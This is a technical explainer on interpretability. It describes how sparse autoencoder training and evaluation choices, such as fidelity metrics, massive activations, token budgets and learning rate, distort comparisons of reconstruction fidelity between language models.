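# How autoencoder training settings distort comparisons of reconstruction fidelity between language models

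## What is compared when autoencoder fidelity is compared across models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as an activation, which is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. The value of $d$ is 768 in GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and 8,192 in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Researchers can record activations at several places in a layer. They most often choose the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output and from which all later layers take their input. Some instead record the output of a single attention block or MLP (the feed-forward block that follows attention).

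The individual entries of an activation seldom have a clear meaning. One explanation is superposition, in which a model may represent many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space. This works if only a few concepts are active on any given token. A sparse autoencoder (autoencoder for short) is a small network trained to recover these directions from the activations of a finished language model, called the subject model. Its hidden layer has many units, called latents, each with its own direction. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of the directions of the few latents that are active.

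Fidelity is how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. Researchers now train autoencoders on many subject models, so it is natural to compare fidelity scores across models. One model's activations may appear harder to rebuild than another's because of the models themselves, or because of how researchers trained or scored the autoencoders.

### The autoencoder and its variants

Most designs start from a version with a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it is

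$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder subtracts $b_{\text{pre}}$, a learned vector that centers the activation. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows, one per latent. Each latent's pre-activation is the dot product of its row with the centered activation, plus its entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$. The ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero. The result is $z$, a list of $n$ numbers that should be mostly zeros. The decoder multiplies each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by the value of its latent, sums the results and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back. The width $n$ is larger than $d$, sometimes four times as large and sometimes several hundred times.

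Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The squared error pulls the reconstruction toward the original, while the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values, pulls those values toward zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. Researchers want to limit L0, the average number of active latents per token, but they penalize L1 instead because L0 gives no usable gradient. The L1 penalty also makes active latents too small, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They illustrate it with a single latent $f$ whose correct value is 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so the autoencoder outputs half the correct value even though it could output exactly 1.

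TopK autoencoders drop the penalty. They compute

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and zeroes the rest, and they train on squared error alone. L0 then equals $k$ by construction, so an experimenter can run two subject models at the same L0 without tuning anything. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that one token may use more than $k$ latents and another fewer. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. Gated autoencoders, the subject of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper, use one computation to decide whether a latent is active and another to estimate its value, and apply the L1 penalty only to the former.

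The type of autoencoder affects the fidelity score even when the language model is the same. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), JumpReLU autoencoders trained on the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 9B had fidelity similar to or better than that of TopK and Gated autoencoders at any given L0.

### Measures of fidelity

The simplest measure is the mean squared error, $\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, which depends on the scale of the activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a release of several hundred autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, note that raw activation norms can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. The same MSE could therefore mean an excellent reconstruction at one layer or site and a very poor one at another.

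Dividing by the variance of the activations removes the scale:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. This is the fraction of variance unexplained. An autoencoder that always outputs the mean gets 1 and a perfect one gets 0; explained variance is one minus FVU.

FVU counts an error of a given size the same in every direction, although some errors disturb the subject model's predictions far more than others. To capture that, researchers splice the reconstruction into the model. They run the model up to the chosen site, replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, let the remaining layers finish, and measure the cross-entropy of the next-token predictions. Cross-entropy (CE) is the loss that language models minimize in training, and the unit here is the nat. The measure is the rise

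$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x).$$

Even within one model, autoencoders with similar FVU can differ in $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly equal FVU for residual-stream, attention and MLP autoencoders on Gemma 2, but $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ was consistently higher on the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because the residual stream is the only channel from earlier layers to later ones, whereas a single attention or MLP block contributes only a small part of it, so even a large error in that block's output changes the stream little.

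Loss recovered compares the rise with the damage from deleting the activation altogether, which researchers call zero-ablation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}.$$

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for autoencoders, use a rearranged form of the same quantity.

All of these scores should be reported with L0 and width, because reconstruction gets easier with more active latents and with more latents to choose from. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing. Even at equal width, scores are not directly comparable across models, because larger subject models tend to need wider autoencoders to reach the same error.

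### What zero-ablation does to the score

The denominator of loss recovered depends on the subject model and the site, not on the autoencoder trained there. In the residual stream it is usually very large. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Gemma-7B has a cross-entropy loss of 2.54 without any intervention and 30.36 when the residual stream at layer 13 is deleted. With one of their Gated autoencoders at that site, which has about five active latents per token, the loss is 3.01. That increase of 0.47 nats is serious damage, yet the autoencoder's loss recovered is 98.3%.

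At the MLP output of the same layer, deletion raises the loss to only 2.588. An autoencoder there with 36 active latents raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, to 2.553, and scores 76%. So the autoencoder that raises the loss about forty times as much scores much higher.

The score can exceed 100%. At the attention output of layer 27, an autoencoder with practically no active latents scored 121%. Its output was effectively constant, yet it gave a lower loss than the true activation did. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's pretraining data, with the result that replacing the activation with its average happened to improve predictions at this site.

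Gao and colleagues give the best-known example. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scores 98.2% on loss recovered. With the reconstruction spliced in, however, GPT-4 does only as well as a language model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Someone who saw only the first number would conclude that almost nothing was missing. The compute measure is easier to interpret, but it requires knowing how loss falls with compute in the subject model's family, which outsiders seldom know.

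A 0.3-nat rise in loss scores 98.9% at layer 13 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, where deletion raises the loss by about 28 nats, but 97.0% at layer 27, where deletion raises it by about 10. The unrecovered share nearly triples even though the damage is the same. Two subject models with different deletion losses would show the same kind of gap even if their autoencoders did equal harm.

### How one dominant direction hides error

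FVU has a different weakness, which affects comparisons between models more. Many language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens. These make the activations vary far more along one direction than along all others. In the middle layers of ten models, Delisle and Tan (2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*) found that the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, held between 70% and 99.9% of the total variance.

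Let $w_1$ be that direction's share of the variance. The reconstruction error splits into a part along the direction and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. Dividing by the total variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{along}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}}.$$

In Delisle and Tan's experiments the error along the dominant direction made up less than 0.3% of all the error, so the first term nearly vanishes. What is left is

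$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

When $w_1 = 0.9$, the usual score understates the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of 10. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.9989 and the factor is about 890. Autoencoders on that model explain 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

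Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders on all of these models with $k = 64$ and a width of $4d$. The table gives their results for nine of the models, in order of total FVU. Each FVU is an average over three to five runs with different random seeds, but the rise in cross-entropy comes from a single run.

| Subject model | $w_1$ | Total FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
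|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.089 |
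| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the best total FVU but the worst FVU outside the dominant direction. Gemma-2-9B has the worst total FVU by a wide margin, yet it ties with GPT-2 for the smallest rise in cross-entropy. The ranking by total FVU matches the ranking by $w_1$, except that two Pythia models are swapped. Comparing these models by explained variance would therefore mostly measure how concentrated their activation variance is in the dominant direction.

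The FVU outside the dominant direction is not necessarily the true measure of fidelity, because the dominant direction matters a great deal to the subject model. When Delisle and Tan replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's value along it with the average, cross-entropy rose from 2.58 to 8.44, so a reconstruction that got it wrong would be useless. But total FVU gives nearly all its weight to this direction, which is the easiest component to reconstruct. A single number per token describes it, and some models need even less. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the value with the average for each token position left the loss unchanged.

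The values in the cross-entropy column are not directly comparable across models either. They are measured in nats per predicted token, and models tokenize text differently. The models also start from different losses, 4.54 for Pythia-70M and 2.51 for Qwen-2.5-7B in these tests, and the same increase may not mean the same loss of ability at both levels.

Seemingly minor evaluation choices have effects of similar size. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each activation's entries and scale the result to unit length before computing any error. For one of Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoders, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total error in the original space, but 1.03 times in the normalized space. Context length also matters: the same published autoencoder for Pythia-160M had a total FVU of 0.024 on text in 128-token chunks and 0.119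 on text packed into 2,049-token contexts. The dominant direction's share of variance fell from 88% with the short chunks to 33% with the long contexts, while the FVU outside it changed little (0.194 and 0.178).

### What goes into a measured gap

An autoencoder trained on model A may score better than one trained on model B for several reasons. The two models may differ in structure, so that B's activations need more directions at once or contain more that no sparse sum can capture. The recipe, meaning everything the experimenter chose, from the number of training tokens to the learning rate and the preprocessing, may suit A better than B. The metric may favor A, as total FVU favors Qwen-2.5-7B. Some of the gap may also be due to the random seeds.

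A little notation keeps these apart. Fix one yardstick and let $F(m, r)$ be the average score over seeds for subject model $m$ under recipe $r$. A single run gives $F(m, r)$ plus some noise $\varepsilon$. If the experimenter used recipe $r_1$ on A and $r_2$ on B, the measured gap is

$$\big[F(A, r_1) - F(B, r_1)\big] + \big[F(B, r_1) - F(B, r_2)\big] + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B).$$

The first bracket is the difference between the models under one recipe. The second is what B gains or loses from a change of recipe, and it does not depend on A.

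A confound is a difference of the second kind, one that changes along with the subject model and affects fidelity by itself. It is easy to introduce one when comparing autoencoders from the *Gemma Scope* release. For Gemma 2 27B, Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens. For most layers of the 2B model, the narrowest autoencoders have about 16,000 latents and were trained on 4 billion tokens. A comparison between the two sets would mix the effects of width and token budget with the difference between the models. Using the same settings for both models removes this sort of confound and makes the second bracket zero.

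An interaction survives that remedy. It exists when the gap between the models itself depends on the recipe, so that

$$\big[F(A, r_1) - F(B, r_1)\big] \neq \big[F(A, r_2) - F(B, r_2)\big].$$

Some property of one subject model lowers fidelity under one training recipe but does little or no harm under another. Checking that both models got the same settings cannot detect this, because the settings were the same.

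Delisle and Tan compared autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have the same dimension, so the autoencoders had the same width as well as the same $k$. Outside the dominant direction, Qwen's FVU was 0.330 and Gemma's was 0.217, a gap of 0.113. Delisle and Tan then changed only how the dominant direction was handled, removing it from the activations before training and adding it back to the output afterward. Qwen's FVU outside that direction fell to 0.218, while Gemma's fell only to 0.215, which reduced the gap to 0.003. Qwen improved so much because, on tokens with massive activations, its ordinary autoencoder had used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions that partly overlap the dominant one, leaving almost none for anything else. The new method uses one extra number per token, but when Delisle and Tan cut $k$ to 63 to compensate, 99.4% of Qwen's improvement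 remained.

Under the usual recipe, Qwen was harder to reconstruct than Gemma because of a real property of its activations. But treating one direction differently removes nearly all of the 0.113 gap, so the gap doesn't show that Qwen's activations are harder to describe sparsely than Gemma's.

Interactions also arise through dead latents, which never activate and so contribute nothing to any reconstruction. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with the same recipe on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3. They traced the deaths to a large constant offset in AlphaFold3's activations, which fixes the sign of many pre-activations regardless of the input. Subtracting the mean activation beforehand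 cut the share of latents dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. AlphaFold3 is an extreme case, and they trained autoencoders without dead latents on every language model in their comparison. An interaction is likely to be smaller between language models, and so harder to notice.

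## Too few training tokens: how an equal budget can penalize the larger model

Training two autoencoders on the same number of tokens can put the larger subject model at a disadvantage. Its autoencoder usually has more latents, so each latent has fewer examples to learn from. When both runs stop at the same point, the smaller model's autoencoder may be close to the best fidelity it can reach while the larger model's is still far from it. The resulting gap in fidelity then looks like a difference between the subject models.

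### Why a wider autoencoder learns less from the same text

Researchers often set the width as a fixed multiple of the activation's dimension, so doubling the dimension doubles the number of latents. In a TopK autoencoder, a budget of $T$ tokens produces $Tk$ activations in total, and the average number per latent is

$$a = \frac{T\,k}{n}.$$

Training on 10 million tokens with $k = 8$ produces 80 million latent activations. The average latent therefore activates about 4,900 times at a width of 16,384 and about 2,400 times at a width of 32,768. For autoencoders without a fixed $k$, the same calculation works with L0 in place of $k$.

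The number matters because a latent learns from the tokens on which it is active. Its direction starts out random, and each time it activates, training moves the direction slightly to reduce the error on that token. On all other tokens the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the squared error gives it no gradient. After only a few activations, its direction still depends heavily on the random start and on the handful of tokens that activated it. Some latents may hardly have activated, which leaves each of the others to cover several unrelated concepts. Both problems make the reconstruction worse.

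Training examples are also spread very unevenly across latents. A latent for commas might activate on one token in twenty, and a latent for an obscure technical term on one in a million. Ten million tokens contain about ten examples of the obscure term, however wide the autoencoder is. Wider autoencoders tend to add latents for rarer and more specific things, so the additional latents probably get far fewer examples than the average latent.

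A short training run adds a shortfall to whatever error the autoencoder would have had if training had continued. Let $E_m(T)$ be the error on subject model $m$ after $T$ tokens, $E_m(\infty)$ the level at which it would settle, and $s_m(T)$ the difference between them. The measured gap is then

$$E_A(T) - E_B(T) = \big[E_A(\infty) - E_B(\infty)\big] + \big[s_A(T) - s_B(T)\big].$$

Only the first bracket reflects the subject models under a finished recipe. The second bracket disappears when the two shortfalls are equal or both negligible, but using the same $T$ for both models does not guarantee either. Undertraining is thus an interaction in the sense of the previous section, because the gap between the models changes with a setting they share.

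### How many tokens a wider autoencoder needs

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many widths to convergence, meaning until the loss was within a small tolerance of its final level. The number of tokens this took grew with the width $n$, roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the required tokens by about 1.5 or 1.6, and an eightfold increase multiplies them by 3.5 to 3.9.

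On these figures, an equal token budget is too small for the wider autoencoder. Doubling the tokens whenever the width doubles would equalize activations per latent, but that overcorrects, because wider autoencoders need fewer activations per latent to converge. Gao and colleagues point out that this requirement can't keep falling indefinitely, because the number of tokens that give each latent any gradient would approach zero.

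The exponents are rough because the fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues tried only a coarse set of learning rates, and the number of tokens to convergence depends on the learning rate. Each exponent also comes from autoencoders of different widths trained on a single subject model, so it doesn't show whether a larger subject model would need more tokens at the same width, which matters just as much for comparisons between models.

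A sensible alternative to training to convergence is to fix an amount of compute and choose the width and number of tokens that give the lowest error for it. Developers of language models often do this because they want good predictions from a reasonable amount of compute. Gao and colleagues consider it harder to justify for autoencoders, which are trained for their latents rather than their reconstructions. They suggest that the ideal training budget lies somewhere between the compute-optimal one and the one needed for convergence.

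A fixed compute budget penalizes the larger subject model even more than a fixed token budget does. Most of the compute per token goes to multiplying the activation by the encoder matrix, which has $n \times d$ entries. If both $n$ and $d$ double, each token takes four times as much compute, so the same budget covers a quarter of the tokens.

Scores from unfinished runs also depend on training details that matter much less at convergence. Gao and colleagues found that batch size substantially affected the best error for a given amount of compute, but had little effect on the error at convergence if they set the other training parameters suitably. The same was true of clipping large gradients. Batch size also determines how many updates a token budget allows. Ten million tokens make about 4,900 updates in batches of 2,048, but 76 in batches of 131,072, the size Gao and colleagues mostly used.

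How large a shortfall would it take to cancel the advantage of a wider autoencoder? Gao and colleagues' fit for the converged error on GPT-4, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the mean, gives some idea:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The second term doesn't contain $n$, so that error remains at any width. With $k = 32$, the formula gives an error of about 0.51 at a width of 16,384 and 0.47 at 32,768. Once both autoencoders have converged, doubling the width lowers the error by only about 0.03. The wider one loses this advantage if its training stops early enough to add about 0.03 to its error.

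### An equal budget on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M

A research log from February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, gives an example. Its author trained 36 TopK autoencoders, each on 10 million tokens, for two Pythia models. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and a dimension of 512, and Pythia-410M has 24 layers and a dimension of 1,024. The autoencoders were 32 times as wide as the model's dimension, which gives the widths of 16,384 and 32,768 used in the example above. For each model, the author trained autoencoders on an early, a middle and a late layer, with $k$ from 8 to 256.

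The main score measures fidelity by the subject model's loss:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(x)}.$$

A score of 1 means that splicing in the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means that it doubles the loss. This score is different from the "loss recovered" metric defined earlier.

At the middle layer with $k = 8$, the score was 0.340 on the 70M model and 0.235 on the 410M model. The reconstructions raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger model's by 76.5%. Explained variance was higher on the larger model (0.961 versus 0.807), mainly because that model's activations have about 18 times the variance. The larger model scored lower at all six values of $k$, by 0.017 to 0.106.

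The author interpolated between the tested values of $k$ to estimate how many active latents each model needs at the middle layer to reach a score of 0.90. The estimates were 117 for the 70M model and 188 for the 410M model. Someone could easily conclude from this that the larger model's activations are harder to describe sparsely.

But the author suspected undertraining, because in many runs fewer latents were alive on the larger model. To test this, the author retrained the middle-layer autoencoders with $k = 32$ on ten times as many tokens.

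| Subject model | Tokens | Activations per latent | Score | Rise in loss | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 10 million | 19,500 | 0.731 | 26.9% | 61.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 10 million | 9,800 | 0.714 | 28.6% | 50.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 100 million | 195,000 | 0.898 | 10.2% | 94.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 100 million | 98,000 | 0.920 | 8.0% | 94.1% |

With longer training, both scores rose sharply, and the larger model's score overtook the smaller model's. After 100 million tokens, the autoencoder on the 410M model scored 0.920 with 32 active latents. Based on the shorter runs, it would have needed about 188 to reach 0.90. Most of that apparent need for more active latents was due to training on too few tokens.

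The reversal in order is weaker evidence than the rise in scores. The original gap at $k = 32$ was 0.017, and it was 0.006 in a second set of 10-million-token runs with the same stated settings, so the two models were nearly level at that budget. Each condition has a single training run, and the log has no estimate of how much a score varies when the autoencoder is retrained. The improvements of 0.167 and 0.206 are unlikely to be due to chance, since they are roughly ten times the original gap. But the log includes the name of the training library only for the 100-million-token runs, so settings other than the number of tokens may also have changed.

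The author's confidence intervals for the two models overlap at $k = 8$, where the gap was largest. They come from resampling the evaluation text, so they don't cover variation between training runs. The author gives more weight to the fact that the larger model scored lower at every $k$. That consistency is evidence against noise in any one comparison, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a budget too small for the wider autoencoder would bias all six comparisons in the same direction.

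The score also favors the smaller model because it divides the damage by the subject model's own loss. A better language model has a lower loss, so the same damage in nats gives it a worse score. At $k = 8$ the reconstructions would do less damage in nats to the 410M model if its own loss were more than 14% below that of the 70M model, and at $k = 32$ a difference of 6% would be enough. A model six times as large could well have a loss that much lower, in which case the original finding would depend on the choice of metric as well as on the length of training. This bias does not undermine the result at 100 million tokens, where the larger model scored better despite it.

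At $k = 8$, the author trained only the 70M autoencoder for longer. With 50 million tokens, its score rose from 0.340 to 0.670 and its alive fraction from 13% to 44%. The increase in score is about three times the gap between the models at 10 million tokens. Without a matching run on the 410M model, it is unclear whether the gap at $k = 8$ would shrink, disappear or reverse.

### Do activations per latent explain the difference?

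The second set of runs, which covered only the middle layer with $k$ from 8 to 64, allows a rough check of the mechanism. Because the autoencoder on the 410M model is twice as wide, doubling its $k$ gives it the same number of activations per latent as the one on the 70M model. The table pairs the runs from *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* on that basis.

| Activations per latent | Latents alive, Pythia-70M | Latents alive, Pythia-410M |
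|---|---|---|
| 4,900 | 15.2% ($k = 8$) | 25.4% ($k = 16$) |
| 9,800 | 37.1% ($k = 16$) | 51.4% ($k = 32$) |
| 19,500 | 63.2% ($k = 32$) | 65.0% ($k = 64$) |

The larger model had the lower alive fraction in every case at equal $k$, but the higher one at equal activations per latent. We would expect this if the larger model's latents simply had too few examples.

The pairing also corrects a bias in the measurement. The author counted a latent as alive if it activated at least once on about 51,000 tokens of evaluation text. With $k = 8$, latents average 25 activations each on that text at the smaller width but only 12.5 at the larger. More of the wider autoencoder's latents would therefore look dead even if both had trained equally well. Gao and colleagues, by comparison, call a latent dead only after 10 million tokens without an activation.

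Activations per latent can't be the whole explanation. The 70M autoencoder trained with $k = 8$ on 50 million tokens had about 24,400 activations per latent, more than any run in the table, yet only 44% of its latents were alive. The value of $k$ seems to matter separately, partly because a smaller $k$ also means fewer activations during evaluation.

An equal budget does not always penalize the larger model. At the late layer, the autoencoders on the 70M model had very low alive fractions, which the author takes as a sign that they were the undertrained ones. The late-layer comparison is also flawed because that layer is the last one in Pythia-70M, whereas Pythia-410M has several more after it.

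### When fidelity levels off

Training curves show whether a token budget was large enough, at least for one subject model. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their TopK and ReLU autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B after 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. Many of the scores made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. Karvonen and colleagues caution that small numerical improvements can accompany large qualitative ones, and say that larger budgets may be worthwhile, especially for wider autoencoders.

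Based on the exponents from Gao and colleagues, an autoencoder with 65,000 latents would need about 115 to 125 million tokens to reach the stage of training that one with 16,000 latents reaches after 50 million. This assumes that the exponents carry over to Gemma, which is uncertain.

A curve can also look flat because of the metric. Loss recovered is so insensitive in the residual stream that it could appear to level off while the autoencoder was still making useful progress in nats.

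A checkpoint from a long run is not equivalent to a finished shorter run. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero over the last fifth of training. Their checkpoint at 150 million tokens precedes this decay, so it may understate what a run planned for that length would have achieved. Part of the improvement between 150 and 500 million tokens may therefore come from the falling learning rate rather than the extra data.

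Reconstruction error is probably the best measure to monitor during training. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. Two were BatchTopK autoencoders and two were Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn several nested sets of latents at once. Squared error separated the four more clearly than any of the benchmark scores for latent quality, and it fluctuated less from one checkpoint to the next. Two of those benchmark scores got worse with training in some settings, so a researcher who used them to decide when to stop could stop far too early. Because all four autoencoders had the same subject model, the experiment can't show that an ordering of different subject models would be equally stable.

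A simple check is to double the budget and see whether the result changes. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, using ReLU autoencoders with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small. They normally trained on 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens, or about 410 million tokens. Training on twice as many samples did not noticeably improve the trade-off between L0 and the rise in cross-entropy. They wanted to make sure that a new training method was not beating an undertrained baseline. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between subject models, and both autoencoders need the check because one may have stopped improving while the other has not.

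The check has to be precise enough for the gap being measured. If each doubling of the training tokens still improves a score by 0.01, ten times the tokens would improve it by about 0.03 at that rate. That is negligible when two models differ by 0.3, but it is larger than the original gap between the Pythia models at $k = 32$.

### Budgets in use

Current token budgets differ by much more than a factor of two. The largest differences in the Pythia family appear in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026), which lists newly trained autoencoders alongside public ones from EleutherAI, the group that developed Pythia. EleutherAI trained each of its Pythia-70M autoencoders on 8.2 billion tokens, while Li used about 200 million.

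The table gives the activations per latent that various budgets imply. For Karvonen and colleagues, it uses one of their target L0 values at their largest width, and for Braun and colleagues, it uses the measured L0 of one autoencoder.

| Autoencoder | Width | Active latents | Tokens | Activations per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, shorter run | 32,768 | 8 | 10 million | 2,400 |
| Pythia-410M, longer run | 32,768 | 32 | 100 million | 98,000 |
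| Li, Pythia-70M | 16,384 | 32 | 200 million | 390,000 |
| Karvonen and colleagues, widest | about 65,000 | 80 | 500 million | 610,000 |
| Braun and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 46,080 | 69 | 410 million | 620,000 |
| EleutherAI, Pythia-70M | 32,768 | 16 | 8.2 billion | 4.0 million |

The number of activations per latent grows more than 1,600-fold from top to bottom, so the 10-million-token runs are far below what other researchers use. Their author calls them a pilot. Their results may be a poor guide to comparisons at several hundred million tokens, where the remaining shortfalls are probably much smaller.

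More training tokens do not guarantee a visibly better score. At layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, EleutherAI's autoencoders leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance unexplained. Li's, trained on roughly one fortieth as many tokens, leave about 10.9% and 15.5%. This doesn't prove that Li's 200 million tokens are sufficient. Li's autoencoders use 32 active latents to EleutherAI's 16, which improves reconstruction and could hide a shortfall in training. They are also half as wide, which has the opposite effect.

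A large number of training tokens can still be too few for a wide autoencoder. Gao and colleagues trained their autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, nearly five times EleutherAI's budget, but this was only about 2,500 tokens per latent, compared with 250,000 for EleutherAI's. They lacked the compute to train it to convergence, so they left it out of their series of converged autoencoders.

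The *Gemma Scope* autoencoders compared earlier raise the same issue in a milder form. Those for Gemma 2 27B were eight times as wide as the narrowest ones for the 2B model but were trained on only twice as many tokens, whereas the exponents above imply a need for 3.5 to 3.9 times as many. If 4 billion tokens were barely enough for the narrow autoencoders, 8 billion would be too few for the wide ones. But 4 billion was probably more than enough, since Karvonen and colleagues saw most of the gains on Gemma-2-2B within 50 million tokens at a similar width. That makes a large shortfall on the 27B model less likely, but only training curves for that model could show whether there was one.

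Researchers can also train autoencoders of equal width on both models. Karvonen and colleagues did this for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using the same three widths, 500 million tokens and target L0 values for each model. At a given width and L0, latents on both models therefore activate the same number of times on average. Gemma's latents may still converge more slowly because their directions have more dimensions. Within either model, the widest autoencoders also have one sixteenth as many activations per latent as the narrowest at the same L0.

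### Whether repeated text counts

A token budget usually counts every token the autoencoder processes, including repeats. Gao and colleagues trained their ReLU autoencoders for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, a budget of 51.2 billion, and their Gated autoencoders for six passes, or 38.4 billion. These runs were baselines in a comparison of autoencoder types, so they do not show how much a repeated token helps compared with a new one.

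How well repeated text substitutes for new text should depend on what limits the autoencoder. If a latent has been trained on enough varied examples but its direction has not settled, another pass over the same text gives it more updates and should help almost as much as new text. But if the corpus contains only ten examples of a rare term, eight passes produce eighty activations from the same ten contexts, and the latent may fit the peculiarities of those ten. Repetition should therefore work better for common latents than for rare ones, and better with a corpus of billions of tokens than with one of a few million.

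Training on too little distinct text can also distort comparisons. Suppose both autoencoders make many passes over the same small corpus and converge, so that their training error stops falling. The wider one has more latents with which to memorize the text, so its training error could be lower while its error on new text is higher. Measuring fidelity on held-out text would reveal this, and reporting the number of distinct tokens separately from the number of passes would let readers judge how likely it is.

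## Learning rate and schedule

The learning rate, written $\eta$, controls how far an autoencoder's weights move at each training update. Experimenters often use the same value for every subject model's autoencoder. This can favor one model, because the best value depends on the autoencoder's width, the dimension and scale of the activations, and the length of training.

### How far one update moves a latent

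Most autoencoder recipes use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update of every weight separately. It keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}.$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If every gradient were 100 times larger, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ would both be 100 times larger, so the step would stay the same. A weight moves by about $\eta$ per update if its gradients are consistent from batch to batch, and by less if they are mostly noise.

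The learning rate $\eta$ is roughly the distance a weight moves in one update, regardless of the weight's size, so the relative change is greater for smaller weights. A latent's decoder direction usually has length 1, so its $d$ entries have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If each entry moves by $\eta$, the whole direction moves by $\eta\sqrt{d}$. With $\eta = 3\times10^{-4}$, one update can shift a direction by up to 0.7% of its length on Pythia-70M, 1.0% on Pythia-410M and 2.7% on Llama-3.1-70B. The same learning rate can therefore produce a larger relative change on a larger model.

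### Width and length of training

Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the autoencoder's width. They also found that the best rate for training to convergence is about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget. A high rate lowers the loss faster at first but leaves it higher at convergence, so it suits a run that stops early.

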